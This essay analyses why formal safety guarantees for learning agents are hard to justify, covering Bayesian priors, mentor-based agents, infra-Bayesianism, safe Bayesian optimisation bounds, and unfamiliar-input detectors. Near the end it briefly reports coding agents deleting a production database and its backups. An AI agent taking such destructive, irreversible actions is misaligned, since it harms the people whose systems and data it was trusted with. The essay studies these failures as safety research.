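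Other agents cause the same difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice uses one outside the class, Bob's assumption is false. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call this the grain of truth problem and say it remains open in general, despite some recent progress.

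### How the choice of language can ruin an agent

Even an agent whose hypotheses include the truth can have a disastrous prior. A prior based on program length depends on the programming language, since a world that takes a page to describe in one language may take a line in another. This matters little for predicting a sequence that a program can generate, because changing the language changes the bound on the agent's errors by a fixed amount. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that agents that choose actions have no such guarantee.

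A "dogmatic" prior can tie an agent to any computable policy. It assigns weight 1/2 to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. Every ordinary world keeps a twentieth of its usual weight. After rescaling, the punishing world has a probability of about 91%, so a departure is worth at most about 0.09, even if it would bring the maximum reward of 1 in every ordinary world. As long as the agent expects more than 0.1 from the policy, it never departs. While it follows the policy, its observations are equally likely under the punishing world and the mixture of ordinary worlds, so the 91% never falls.

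The policy can be worse than tossing a coin. If the agent earns 1 for each correct guess about a sequence of bits, this prior can keep it following a policy that is right only a third of the time. Yet the true world's prior weight has fallen only by a factor of 20, which would weaken Cohen and Hutter's safety bound by at most the same factor. A prior can therefore put positive mass on the truth and still be unreasonable.

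Under another of Leike and Hutter's priors, an agent with a fixed lifetime expects the same reward from every policy, so whether it behaves safely depends on how it breaks ties. This is because each program on the list begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions before they affect the simulated world, and every pattern of scrambling is equally likely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of the ideal Bayesian agent, from acting at all.

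Exploration is the usual remedy for a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding methods such as Thompson sampling. But Leike and Hutter point out that under one exploration method, the agent must take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The pessimistic agent leaves exploration to its mentor. If the mentor departs from the dogmatic policy and receives a positive reward, that one observation rules out the punishing world.

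Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind their bad priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One researcher tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation gives no stable answer. Designers could require a language with a short translation to and from some reference language, but then they would have to justify the reference. The choice of language matters for a safety bound because, if translating between two languages takes 100 bits, the weights they assign to a world can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

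### What supervised experience can change

Cohen and Hutter deal with a tiny w(μ) by letting the mentor act first, which works better than one might expect with so small a weight. Bengio and colleagues show that, for independent observations, the logarithm of the truth's advantage over a rival grows on average by a fixed amount per observation. This amount is the relative entropy, which measures how badly the rival predicts what the truth generates.

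In the earlier lamp example, where a green light has probability 0.8 or 0.2, each observation of a sound machine favours the true model by 1.2 bits on average. A true model that starts 16,000 bits behind would therefore catch up after about 13,000 observations. If the rival model gave a green light probability 0.79, catching up would take about 35 million observations.

Experience separates two models only if they predict different things about what the mentor actually does, so models that differ only in places the mentor never visits keep their relative weights. Because a careful mentor avoids dangerous places, its record is least informative about them.

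Rare disasters are hard to rule out even in familiar places. Suppose one model predicts no disasters and another predicts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step. A million safe steps cut the second model's weight by only 63% relative to the first. This slow learning protects an agent if the second model is true, but it also means designers cannot treat a long safe record as strong evidence that the danger is absent.

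### What the agent's safe history cannot change

The other factor in Cohen and Hutter's bound, c_E, doesn't change however long the mentor acts, because the true world and its twin predict the same observations until the event E happens. The designers therefore have to justify c_E by argument alone.

Designers could make c_E larger by choosing a language with short names for the dangers they know about. That would help least with the unforeseen dangers that Cohen and Hutter designed the agent to handle. The Golden Handcuffs agent has the same weakness, because its penalty also depends on the length of the event's description.

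Bengio and colleagues add that once tampering makes the record of harm inaccurate, the evidence will tend to favour a theory that predicts what the record shows over the true theory of harm. Suppose the two theories start with equal weight, and someone alters the record of an action that was 99% likely to do harm so that it shows no harm. That entry had a probability of 1% under the true theory and nearly 100% under the other, which allows for the tampering. The odds are now about 100 to 1 against the true theory.

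Evidence from elsewhere can reduce an agent's dependence on c_E. Engineers might deliberately overload a spare machine and let the agent observe the damage. If the agent's world-models apply the same physics to both machines, those that predict damage will gain weight. The agent can then avoid the danger because its best models predict it, without needing the twin. The theorem doesn't include this benefit, and such evidence can't be gathered safely for an event that would be disastrous the first time it happened anywhere.

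### When the truth is missing

Bengio and colleagues state that if the data are independent and the truth isn't among the listed theories, the posterior settles on those with the lowest relative entropy to the truth. These theories predict best on average, but they may predict badly in the situations that matter most for safety.

Suppose a machine gives a normal reading on 90% of steps and has a disaster on one step in 10,000. The agent has two models and learns from the records of many such machines. The routine model correctly predicts normal readings on 90% of steps but assigns disaster a probability of one in a million. The cautious model has the correct risk of disaster but predicts normal readings on only 85% of steps.

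Over 1,000 steps, typical data favour the routine model over the cautious one by a factor of about 37,000. Over 10,000 steps, the ordinary readings favour it by a factor of about 10⁴⁷. The data will probably include a disaster or two by then, but each disaster favours the cautious model by a factor of only 100. The cautious model would win in the long run only if its error about normal readings were below about 0.8 percentage points.

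An agent that trusts the routine model would expect a total risk of 1% over the next 10,000 steps, when the real figure is 63%. Planning for the worst credible model doesn't solve the problem, because the cautious model's weight keeps shrinking and eventually falls below any fixed threshold.

The posterior may not settle. Gelb considers an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely at first. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's prediction approaches 1/2, which is a reasonable approximation. But suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the eight tails, the agent puts the chance of another tail at 65%, and the next 16 tosses are all heads. At the end of each later run, it gives a probability of about two-thirds to an outcome that never occurs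 in the next run.

Good performance in every listed world doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere either. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose hypotheses all treat successive observations as independent. The agent takes a bad action until the observations stop alternating between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the good action. In any listed world the pattern soon breaks, so the agent wastes only about two steps on average. In a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever. Adding alternating worlds to the list doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could have the same flaw for a more complicated pattern.

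Choosing the optimal policy for the prior helps only in special cases. In another of the post's examples, the agent's observations contain a Morse code message promising a large reward if it keeps taking an action that loses reward until a certain turn. The promise is false, and another message follows with a new promise. If the prior gives little weight to worlds with false messages, the agent can obey the messages for most of its life, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

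David Freedman showed in the 1960s that, with infinitely many possible outcomes, a Bayesian posterior can settle on a wrong answer even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the right one, however small. Bengio and colleagues cite this work when they restrict their own theorem to countable lists.

A Bayesian agent can't detect such a failure by consulting its own prior. *Pride and Probability* (2024) examines the philosopher Gordon Belot's argument about problems in which the data sequences that lead a Bayesian to the truth form a topologically "small" set. An agent can still be certain of success, because such a set can have probability 1. For example, the sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads approaches one half have probability 1 for a fair coin but form a small set among all possible sequences. The argument doesn't show that such failures are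 common in practice, but it does mean an agent's certainty that it will learn the truth isn't independent evidence that it will.

Posteriors can also be brittle, meaning that a tiny change in a model can greatly change its weight. Suppose one model predicts that a sensor reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an altered version is the same except that it rules out readings within a millionth of 0.373. The two versions differ by a total probability of two in a million, but if a reading falls in that gap, the altered version's posterior drops to zero.

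### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy and collaborators have developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe their world completely. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the results of each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, and the results may follow any of them, even a different one at each step in response to the agent. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it.

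Gelb illustrates the advantage with a betting game. Two yes-or-no questions each have a 50% chance of "yes". An opponent picks one, and a player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. The opponent is a good predictor and picks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one. An ordinary Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to being right expects to gain 5 cents per bet, but is right only a quarter of the time and loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian whose hypothesis allows every way of choosing the question declines to bet.

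The theorems measure regret against the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The agent always takes the second action, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4, even if the first has succeeded more often, because the first action's probability could be as low as 0.3 at the next step.

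Aryal and colleagues also tested agents in a more dangerous setting. One action pays off with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying action sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worst case. The Bayesian agents in the table started with a probability of being in one and maximized expected reward.

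| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. Its caution led to high regret in mostly safe worlds, where its median regret equals that of choosing the worse action 99 times. But the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the truth is missing from the prior, because every agent's hypotheses included risky worlds. The Bayesian with the very wrong prior gave them a weight of 1%, and a pessimistic Bayesian with that prior that ignored less than 1% of its posterior would have started out as cautious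 as the infra-Bayesian agent. The test also had no irreversible states, so the agents could continue after losing 1,000.

Infra-Bayesian theory still assumes that at least one hypothesis on the list is true. That is easier to satisfy when hypotheses can be vague, but a vague hypothesis guarantees less. For example, the hypothesis that any command on a computer destroys data with a probability between 0 and 1 is certainly true, but an agent with only that hypothesis has no reason to prefer one command to another, since the worst case is the same for all of them. To be useful, a hypothesis has to guarantee something about particular commands, and that guarantee may be false. Appel and Kosoy's framework lets designers hedge by listing both vague and detailed hypotheses. If several are true, an agent with low regret will earn on average at least about as much as the best of their guarantees.

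Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has good regret bounds but isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which unknown linear equations restrict the average result of each action. Its regret grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible. However, several small generalizations of that case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

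*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that infra-Bayesianism also doesn't try to address traps. The theory's regret bounds cover repeated choices with no lasting effects, or episodes that start afresh. So although infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption about the truth, an agent that could make irreparable mistakes would still need a mentor or some other source of safe information.

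### Theories that cover only harm

Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. The prior would then not need to include a correct model of the entire world.

Part of the existing proof would still hold after this change. Suppose each theory takes into account everything that has happened so far but predicts only observations that bear on harm. The martingale argument still works if one theory on the list always gives the right probabilities for those observations, even if it can't predict the weather or the next email. A theory of harm might also be much shorter than a theory of the world, so its prior weight could be much larger.

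But the correct theory must include everything that affects harm. A coding agent might theorize that a deleted database can be recovered if a backup exists. That theory could fit thousands of ordinary deletions and still fail in a case like the PocketOS incident, where one call deleted the production database and its backups. The theory leaves out where the provider stores the backups, which may have seemed irrelevant until then. The smaller a theory is, the more such facts it leaves out.

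### The robot and the language-model agent

A prior is easiest to defend for a robot in a closed workshop. Engineers know the equations of motion and may be unsure only about a few constants, such as friction and the mass of the load. Five constants with ten possible values each give 100,000 models, and a computer can easily update the probability of each one. To use Bengio and colleagues' guardrail with 95% confidence, the engineers would need to keep every model with a posterior probability of at least about one in two million.

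The real machine will still differ from all 100,000 models, because a bearing wears or a cable works loose. Engineers can reduce this problem by adding a range of unknown disturbances to each model, which in effect makes it an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. They can also break spare parts on purpose to learn where the dangers are. If people share the workshop, the engineers need much wider ranges of disturbances, and the robot will have to be more cautious.

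Nobody can write a comparable list for a language-model agent working on live computer systems. Its world includes software the designers have never seen, people who change their minds, other AI agents, and attackers who respond to its behaviour. The other agents and the attackers raise the grain of truth problem because they may be as capable as the agent itself. Any prior the agent has is implicit in its trained network, and designers cannot read off the weight it gives to the truth.

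Supervised experience helps with common mistakes but much less with rare ones. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered more than 54,000 coding tasks. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 54,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of containing no example.

Designers could train a separate network to approximate a posterior over theories of harm. Bengio and colleagues cite successful work on causal structures and language models as a sign that this is feasible. They also list the network's errors as an open problem, because neural networks can fail on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, and an agent might learn to find those failures.

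## Can a smoothness bound be justified for a real agent?

Both SafeOpt and the mentor-based agent depend on information that their designers have to obtain. SafeOpt needs the kernel norm bound B and the Lipschitz constant L before its first trial, because together they determine which settings it tries. The mentor-based agent can run without knowing L, but it has to measure how far each new situation is from those its mentor has already handled.

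### No recipe for the kernel norm

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing a kernel norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Some formulas calculate the norm from the function's values at more and more points. In practice these give only lower limits, and they require exact values of a function that the agent can measure only with noise. For many kernels, another formula splits the function into waves and penalises the rapid ones. This explains why rough functions have large norms, but an engineer who knows a motor well still can't tell whether its safety function has a norm of 3 or 30. Fiedler and colleagues know of no current way to derive a numerical bound from realistic assumptions, except in trivial cases. Many other kernel methods avoid the problem because they only need the norm to be finite.

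Guessing a high bound is safe but can stop the agent from exploring at all. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on each function. Performance in the table is the value of the setting the agent judged best, as a share of the highest possible value, with both measured from the safety limit.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
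|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, band width fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

When B was set to only twice its true value, more than two-thirds of runs never started exploring. A bad guess can go unnoticed, as the row for B = 2.5 shows. An engineer who tried that value on all 100 functions would see an overall failure rate just under the permitted 1% and might conclude that the bound was sound, although it fails 13% of the time on one function.

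The norm also depends on the kernel, which the designers have to choose too. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a kernel whose length scale was four times too long, roughly a tenth of runs included an unsafe trial.

### A slope limit in place of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the certified settings, but not to certify them. Certification depends only on the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the measurement noise. If the agent measures a value 0.35 above the safety limit and E is 0.05, the true value is at least 0.30 above the limit. With L = 2, the agent then certifies every setting within 0.30/2 = 0.15 of the measured one.

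If L and E are valid and the starting settings are safe, every trial is safe with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee allows a failure probability δ. A badly chosen kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The designers can also replace the fixed slope with any limit on how far the value can fall, as long as the limit starts at zero and grows continuously with distance. This covers some functions too jagged to have a Lipschitz constant.

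Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect it explores poorly on some unusual functions, though they saw no such case in their tests. LoSBO also requires the noise to have a hard limit, which the bell-shaped noise in many standard models lacks. Near the boundary, noise can push a measurement below the safety limit even when the setting is safe, so Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E where false alarms would be a serious problem.

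LoSBO had no unsafe trial in a million runs, but the researchers had calculated the smoothness bound L from the test functions, by finding the steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. An engineer can't do this for an unknown machine, so the result supports the proof and the method's performance but doesn't show that anyone could supply a valid L.

Tokmak and colleagues similarly object that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant L are both unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating a kernel norm. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to learn L from data. Fiedler and colleagues instead want L to come from existing knowledge of the machine, because the trials needed to estimate it would themselves have to be safe. Control engineers have long worked with limits on how fast one quantity changes with another, and such a limit, unlike a kernel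 norm, has a physical meaning that an engineer can check.

### The spike between the samples

Data alone can't supply either number. Suppose a machine's safety value is exactly 0.5 above the limit at 101 settings spaced 0.01 apart. A constant function fits these measurements, but so does one that is constant except for a dip of 0.6 between two neighbouring settings. The machine would be unsafe at the bottom of the dip, whose sides have a slope of 0.6/0.005 = 120. Testing 1,001 settings would reveal this dip but not one a tenth as wide, with a slope of 1,200. If the engineers already knew that L was at most 2, the original 101 measurements would be enough to show that the settings between them were safe, because the value could fall by at most 0.01 between neighbours.

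*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that estimating an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant requires sampling every possible input, though estimating a lower bound is feasible. According to *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023), one established estimator approaches the true constant as data accumulate but never gives an upper bound from a finite sample. An agent that used this estimate as L would always be too optimistic.

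Kernel norms have the same problem. The function of smallest norm that fits the data gives only a lower limit on the true norm, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains. Suppose the measurements are exact, the smallest-norm function has a norm of 5, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty σ is 0.05 at some untested setting. Now add a ripple that is zero at every tested setting and −0.6 at the untested one. The smallest such ripple has a norm of 0.6/0.05 = 12, which gives the sum a norm of √(5² + 12²) = 13. Both functions fit the data perfectly, so the engineers can't determine from the data whether B = 5 is safe.

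Random testing gives a weaker assurance without assuming smoothness. If 1,000 randomly chosen settings are all safe, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of settings are unsafe. But the tester has to risk trying dangerous settings, and an agent that searches for unusually high rewards may seek out the unsafe settings, however rare they are.

*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) develops a theory based on a function's average slope, because a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly flat everywhere else. Using the average suits ordinary learning, where a rare steep region adds little to the average error, but for an agent that can make a fatal mistake, that region may be the only one that matters.

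### Estimating the norm by assuming a prior

Since data alone can't give an upper bound, any method that estimates one must add an assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) trains a small neural network on artificial functions with known norms, then uses it to predict the norm of the unknown function. As a check, the algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far. If the prediction doesn't exceed the average norm of these functions by a margin that allows for sampling error, the algorithm raises it.

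This gives a valid bound only if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of such random functions. In one example with a true norm of 1, the check required a bound of at least 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the designers make the random functions too smooth.

In a simulation with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt assumed a norm of 0.4 and tried unsafe settings. PACSBO stayed safe even though its random functions were also too smooth. The neural network's prediction probably kept it safe, since the theorem's assumption offered little protection in this simulation. PACSBO also completed 15 trials without a failure on a real pendulum, which a motor-driven arm has to balance upright.

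The 2025 algorithm by Tokmak and colleagues instead assumes that the true norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. With 1,000 random functions, the algorithm can set aside nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next largest as B. At the settings in their tests, this gives 99% confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 90%. Measurement noise adds another 1% risk, so unsafe trials in about 11% of runs would be consistent with the theorem.

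In practice, the estimator did much better, underestimating the norm for only two of 200 test functions. However, the researchers built those functions from randomly placed bumps, much like the random functions inside the algorithm. They also sampled the functions across the whole range, which an agent confined to safe settings can't do. Tests on machines are more informative. The algorithm made 30 safe trials on a real pendulum. It also improved the controllers of six simulated systems without an unsafe trial, whereas SafeOpt with too small a norm crashed a simulated lunar lander.

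Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption puts a prior on the unknown function, so they are essentially in the Bayesian setting. A designer who estimates B this way no longer has to guess its value, but has to assume that the unknown function arose in roughly the way the algorithm generates functions. A function with a narrow, deep dip would be very unusual under that prior, so the estimate offers little protection against one.

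*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* proposes estimating the norm from how fast the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate. But a dip that every sample misses would not affect the observed rate. Other recent papers require the user to supply the norm or a bound on it. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known bound, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes the norm itself is known.

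### Can a better encoding rescue local generalization?

Local generalization depends on how the designers encode the agent's situation as numbers. In the earlier example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, suppose that leaving a spot untreated becomes 20 percentage points more dangerous once it exceeds 3 mm. If size is the only input, spots of 2.999 mm and 3.001 mm are 0.002 mm apart, so L must be at least 100 per millimetre, and closer pairs require larger values without limit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answer that a better encoding would place such spots far apart.

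Such an encoding is easy to write if the designers know about the threshold. They could add a second number that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 10 for larger ones. Any two spots on opposite sides of the threshold are then at least 10 apart, and L = 0.02 allows for the jump. But the designers have then told the agent where the danger begins, which is part of what it was supposed to learn from its mentor. If they don't know about the threshold, they have no reason to add the second number.

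One can also satisfy the assumption without knowing anything about the danger. Suppose an encoding places distinct situations at least 1,000 units apart. Safety is a probability, so it can't differ by more than 1 between two situations, and L = 0.001 is enough for any world. But if the agent treats a situation as familiar only when it has a stored example within 0.01 units, it has to ask its mentor about every new situation. The safety theorem remains true, but its limit on queries becomes useless. If 10,000 situations lie 1,000 units apart on a line, they cover about ten million units, and the limit would be about a billion queries in a run of 10,000 steps.

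A small L means little by itself, because multiplying all distances by ten divides L by ten without changing the world. Local generalization is useful only if a fairly small number of neighbourhoods covers the situations the agent will meet, and the mentor's actions are nearly interchangeable within each one. This is a strong assumption about the world, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the encoding includes more detail, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the encoding's dimension.

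The agent only has to know the distance to the nearest relevant example, not the encoding. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply this distance.

### How good are detectors of unfamiliar inputs?

The theorem needs exact distances, so only a perfect detector would satisfy it, and a good but imperfect one could leave a large total risk. Suppose that over a full run the agent's learner would propose 20 fatal actions in unfamiliar situations. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar situations would miss one of the 20 on average, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the detector could miss only about one unfamiliar situation in 2,000. It would also need few false alarms, because if it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar situations, the agent would have to query in at least 5% of them forever.

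Recent work doesn't suggest that detectors are close to this standard. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even very large models remain limited by their training data. Rare cases, shifts to a new domain and deliberately misleading inputs can still make them confident and wrong. An agent therefore can't assume that a situation is familiar just because it is confident.

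The survey describes several more specialised detectors. One compares the probability that a language model assigns to a text before and after further training on a particular kind of data. If the training made the text much more probable, the text probably resembles that data. Other methods use a language model's general knowledge to help recognise unfamiliar inputs without needing real examples of them. These methods may well help. But the first measures how typical a text is, and a typical command can still be disastrous. Local generalization requires a distance that limits how much the danger can change.

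Researchers are also still building tests of how models cope with unfamiliar data. *OODBench* (2026) introduces one for models that handle both images and text, with a largely automated procedure for separating unfamiliar from familiar data. However, a model can be accurate on unfamiliar data without detecting that it is unfamiliar. It might answer 90% of unfamiliar questions correctly and still give no warning about the other 10%.

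Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest that future theory could use a more realistic model of detection or a weaker form of local generalization. If a theorem included the detector's miss rate, designers would at least know what to measure, but they would still have to estimate that rate for situations nobody thought to test.

### A robot with measurable distances

The smoothness assumption is most plausible for a robot, because its settings and sensor readings are physical quantities and engineers can often calculate how fast one changes with another. Suppose a wheeled robot starts braking 1.5 metres from a wall and slows by 1 metre per second every second. From a speed of v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop. For speeds up to 2 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds at most 2 metres to the stopping distance, so L = 2. At 1 metre per second, the robot stops 1 metre from the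 wall. Going 0.5 metres per second faster adds at most 1 metre to the stopping distance, so the robot can safely try any speed up to 1.5 metres per second, where it would stop with about 0.4 metres to spare.

The engineers can calculate this value of L from the laws of motion, so they don't need to risk a collision to find it. But it's valid only while the brakes behave as the calculation assumes. Suppose the wheels start to skid above 1.4 metres per second and braking becomes half as effective. The robot then needs 2.25 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second and hits the wall, even though nothing in the slower trials suggested it would.

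Feedback can also turn a tiny change of setting into a large change in behaviour. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from balance by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the distance shrinks towards zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. After 1,000 steps, a deviation of 1 mm becomes about 0.9 mm or 1.1 mm, so the two settings look almost equally safe. After 100,000 steps, it is less than 0.0001 mm with the first setting and about 22 metres with the second. A value of L that is valid for a trial of 1,000 steps could therefore be far too low for a trial of 100,000.

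Tokmak and colleagues expect the function to be roughest in unsafe regions, so they estimate a separate norm for each small region around the tested settings. This lets the agent move faster through the smooth middle of the safe region. It helps less near the edge, where the function may steepen and underestimating the norm would do the most damage.

Distances between settings also depend on the engineers' choices. A controller's numbers can have different units, so engineers have to decide how large a change in one equals a given change in another. A robot with a worn bearing may have the same sensor readings as it did when the bearing was new, so the measured distance between the two situations is zero. Engineers can reduce these problems by adding sensors, keeping trials short, limiting the range of settings and choosing a generous L. For a well-understood machine in a controlled space,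 a slope limit with a good margin is a reasonable assumption, though not a certainty.

### One character in a command

Distances are much harder to define for a language-model agent that runs commands. On many systems, the command "rm -r ./data" deletes a folder called "data" inside the current folder. Without the dot, it deletes a folder called "data" at the top level of the whole file system, which might hold a company's records. If distance is the number of changed characters, these two commands are the smallest possible distance apart, but the first may be harmless and the second catastrophic. L then has to be about 1 per character, which is so large that the guarantee gives no protection even one character away, and the agent can rely only on exact copies of its mentor's commands.

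Even repeating a safe command exactly may not be safe, because a deletion that is harmless in a test copy of a system can be ruinous in the live one. The GPT-5.6 deletions mostly involved a variable that held a directory's location. Whether a command that uses such a variable is safe depends on the variable's current value, which doesn't appear in the command. A useful encoding would have to include the state of the system, even facts that the agent may not have checked, such as where the backups are.

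A neural network's internal representation might measure the distance between commands better than counting characters does. A model that has learned what the dot means could place the two deletion commands far apart. But nobody can check every pair of commands, and a single dangerous pair that the network places close together would break the assumption. An attacker could also search for such pairs.

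Designers could instead encode each command by its effects, such as the list of files it would delete. The two commands would then be far apart if one deletes temporary files and the other deletes customer records. The agent could find these effects in advance by running the command on an isolated copy of the system. This works only if the copy matches the real system in every relevant way, and it can't show how a customer or another company's server would respond.

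The number of possible commands is also a problem, because the mentor-based theorem's limits grow with the number of actions. An alphabet of 100 characters allows 10¹⁰⁰ commands of 50 characters. Designers would have to restrict the agent to a short menu of operations or group commands into types. But a type such as "delete a folder" would include both the harmless command and the catastrophic one.

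It may be easier to change the system than to find the right encoding. If every deletion first moves the files to storage the agent can't reach, somebody can recover them in a few minutes when the agent leaves out the dot. The two commands are then almost equally safe, so the agent no longer needs an encoding that separates them. But designers can't make every action reversible this way. A backup doesn't help if the agent sends a payment to the wrong account or publishes a password.
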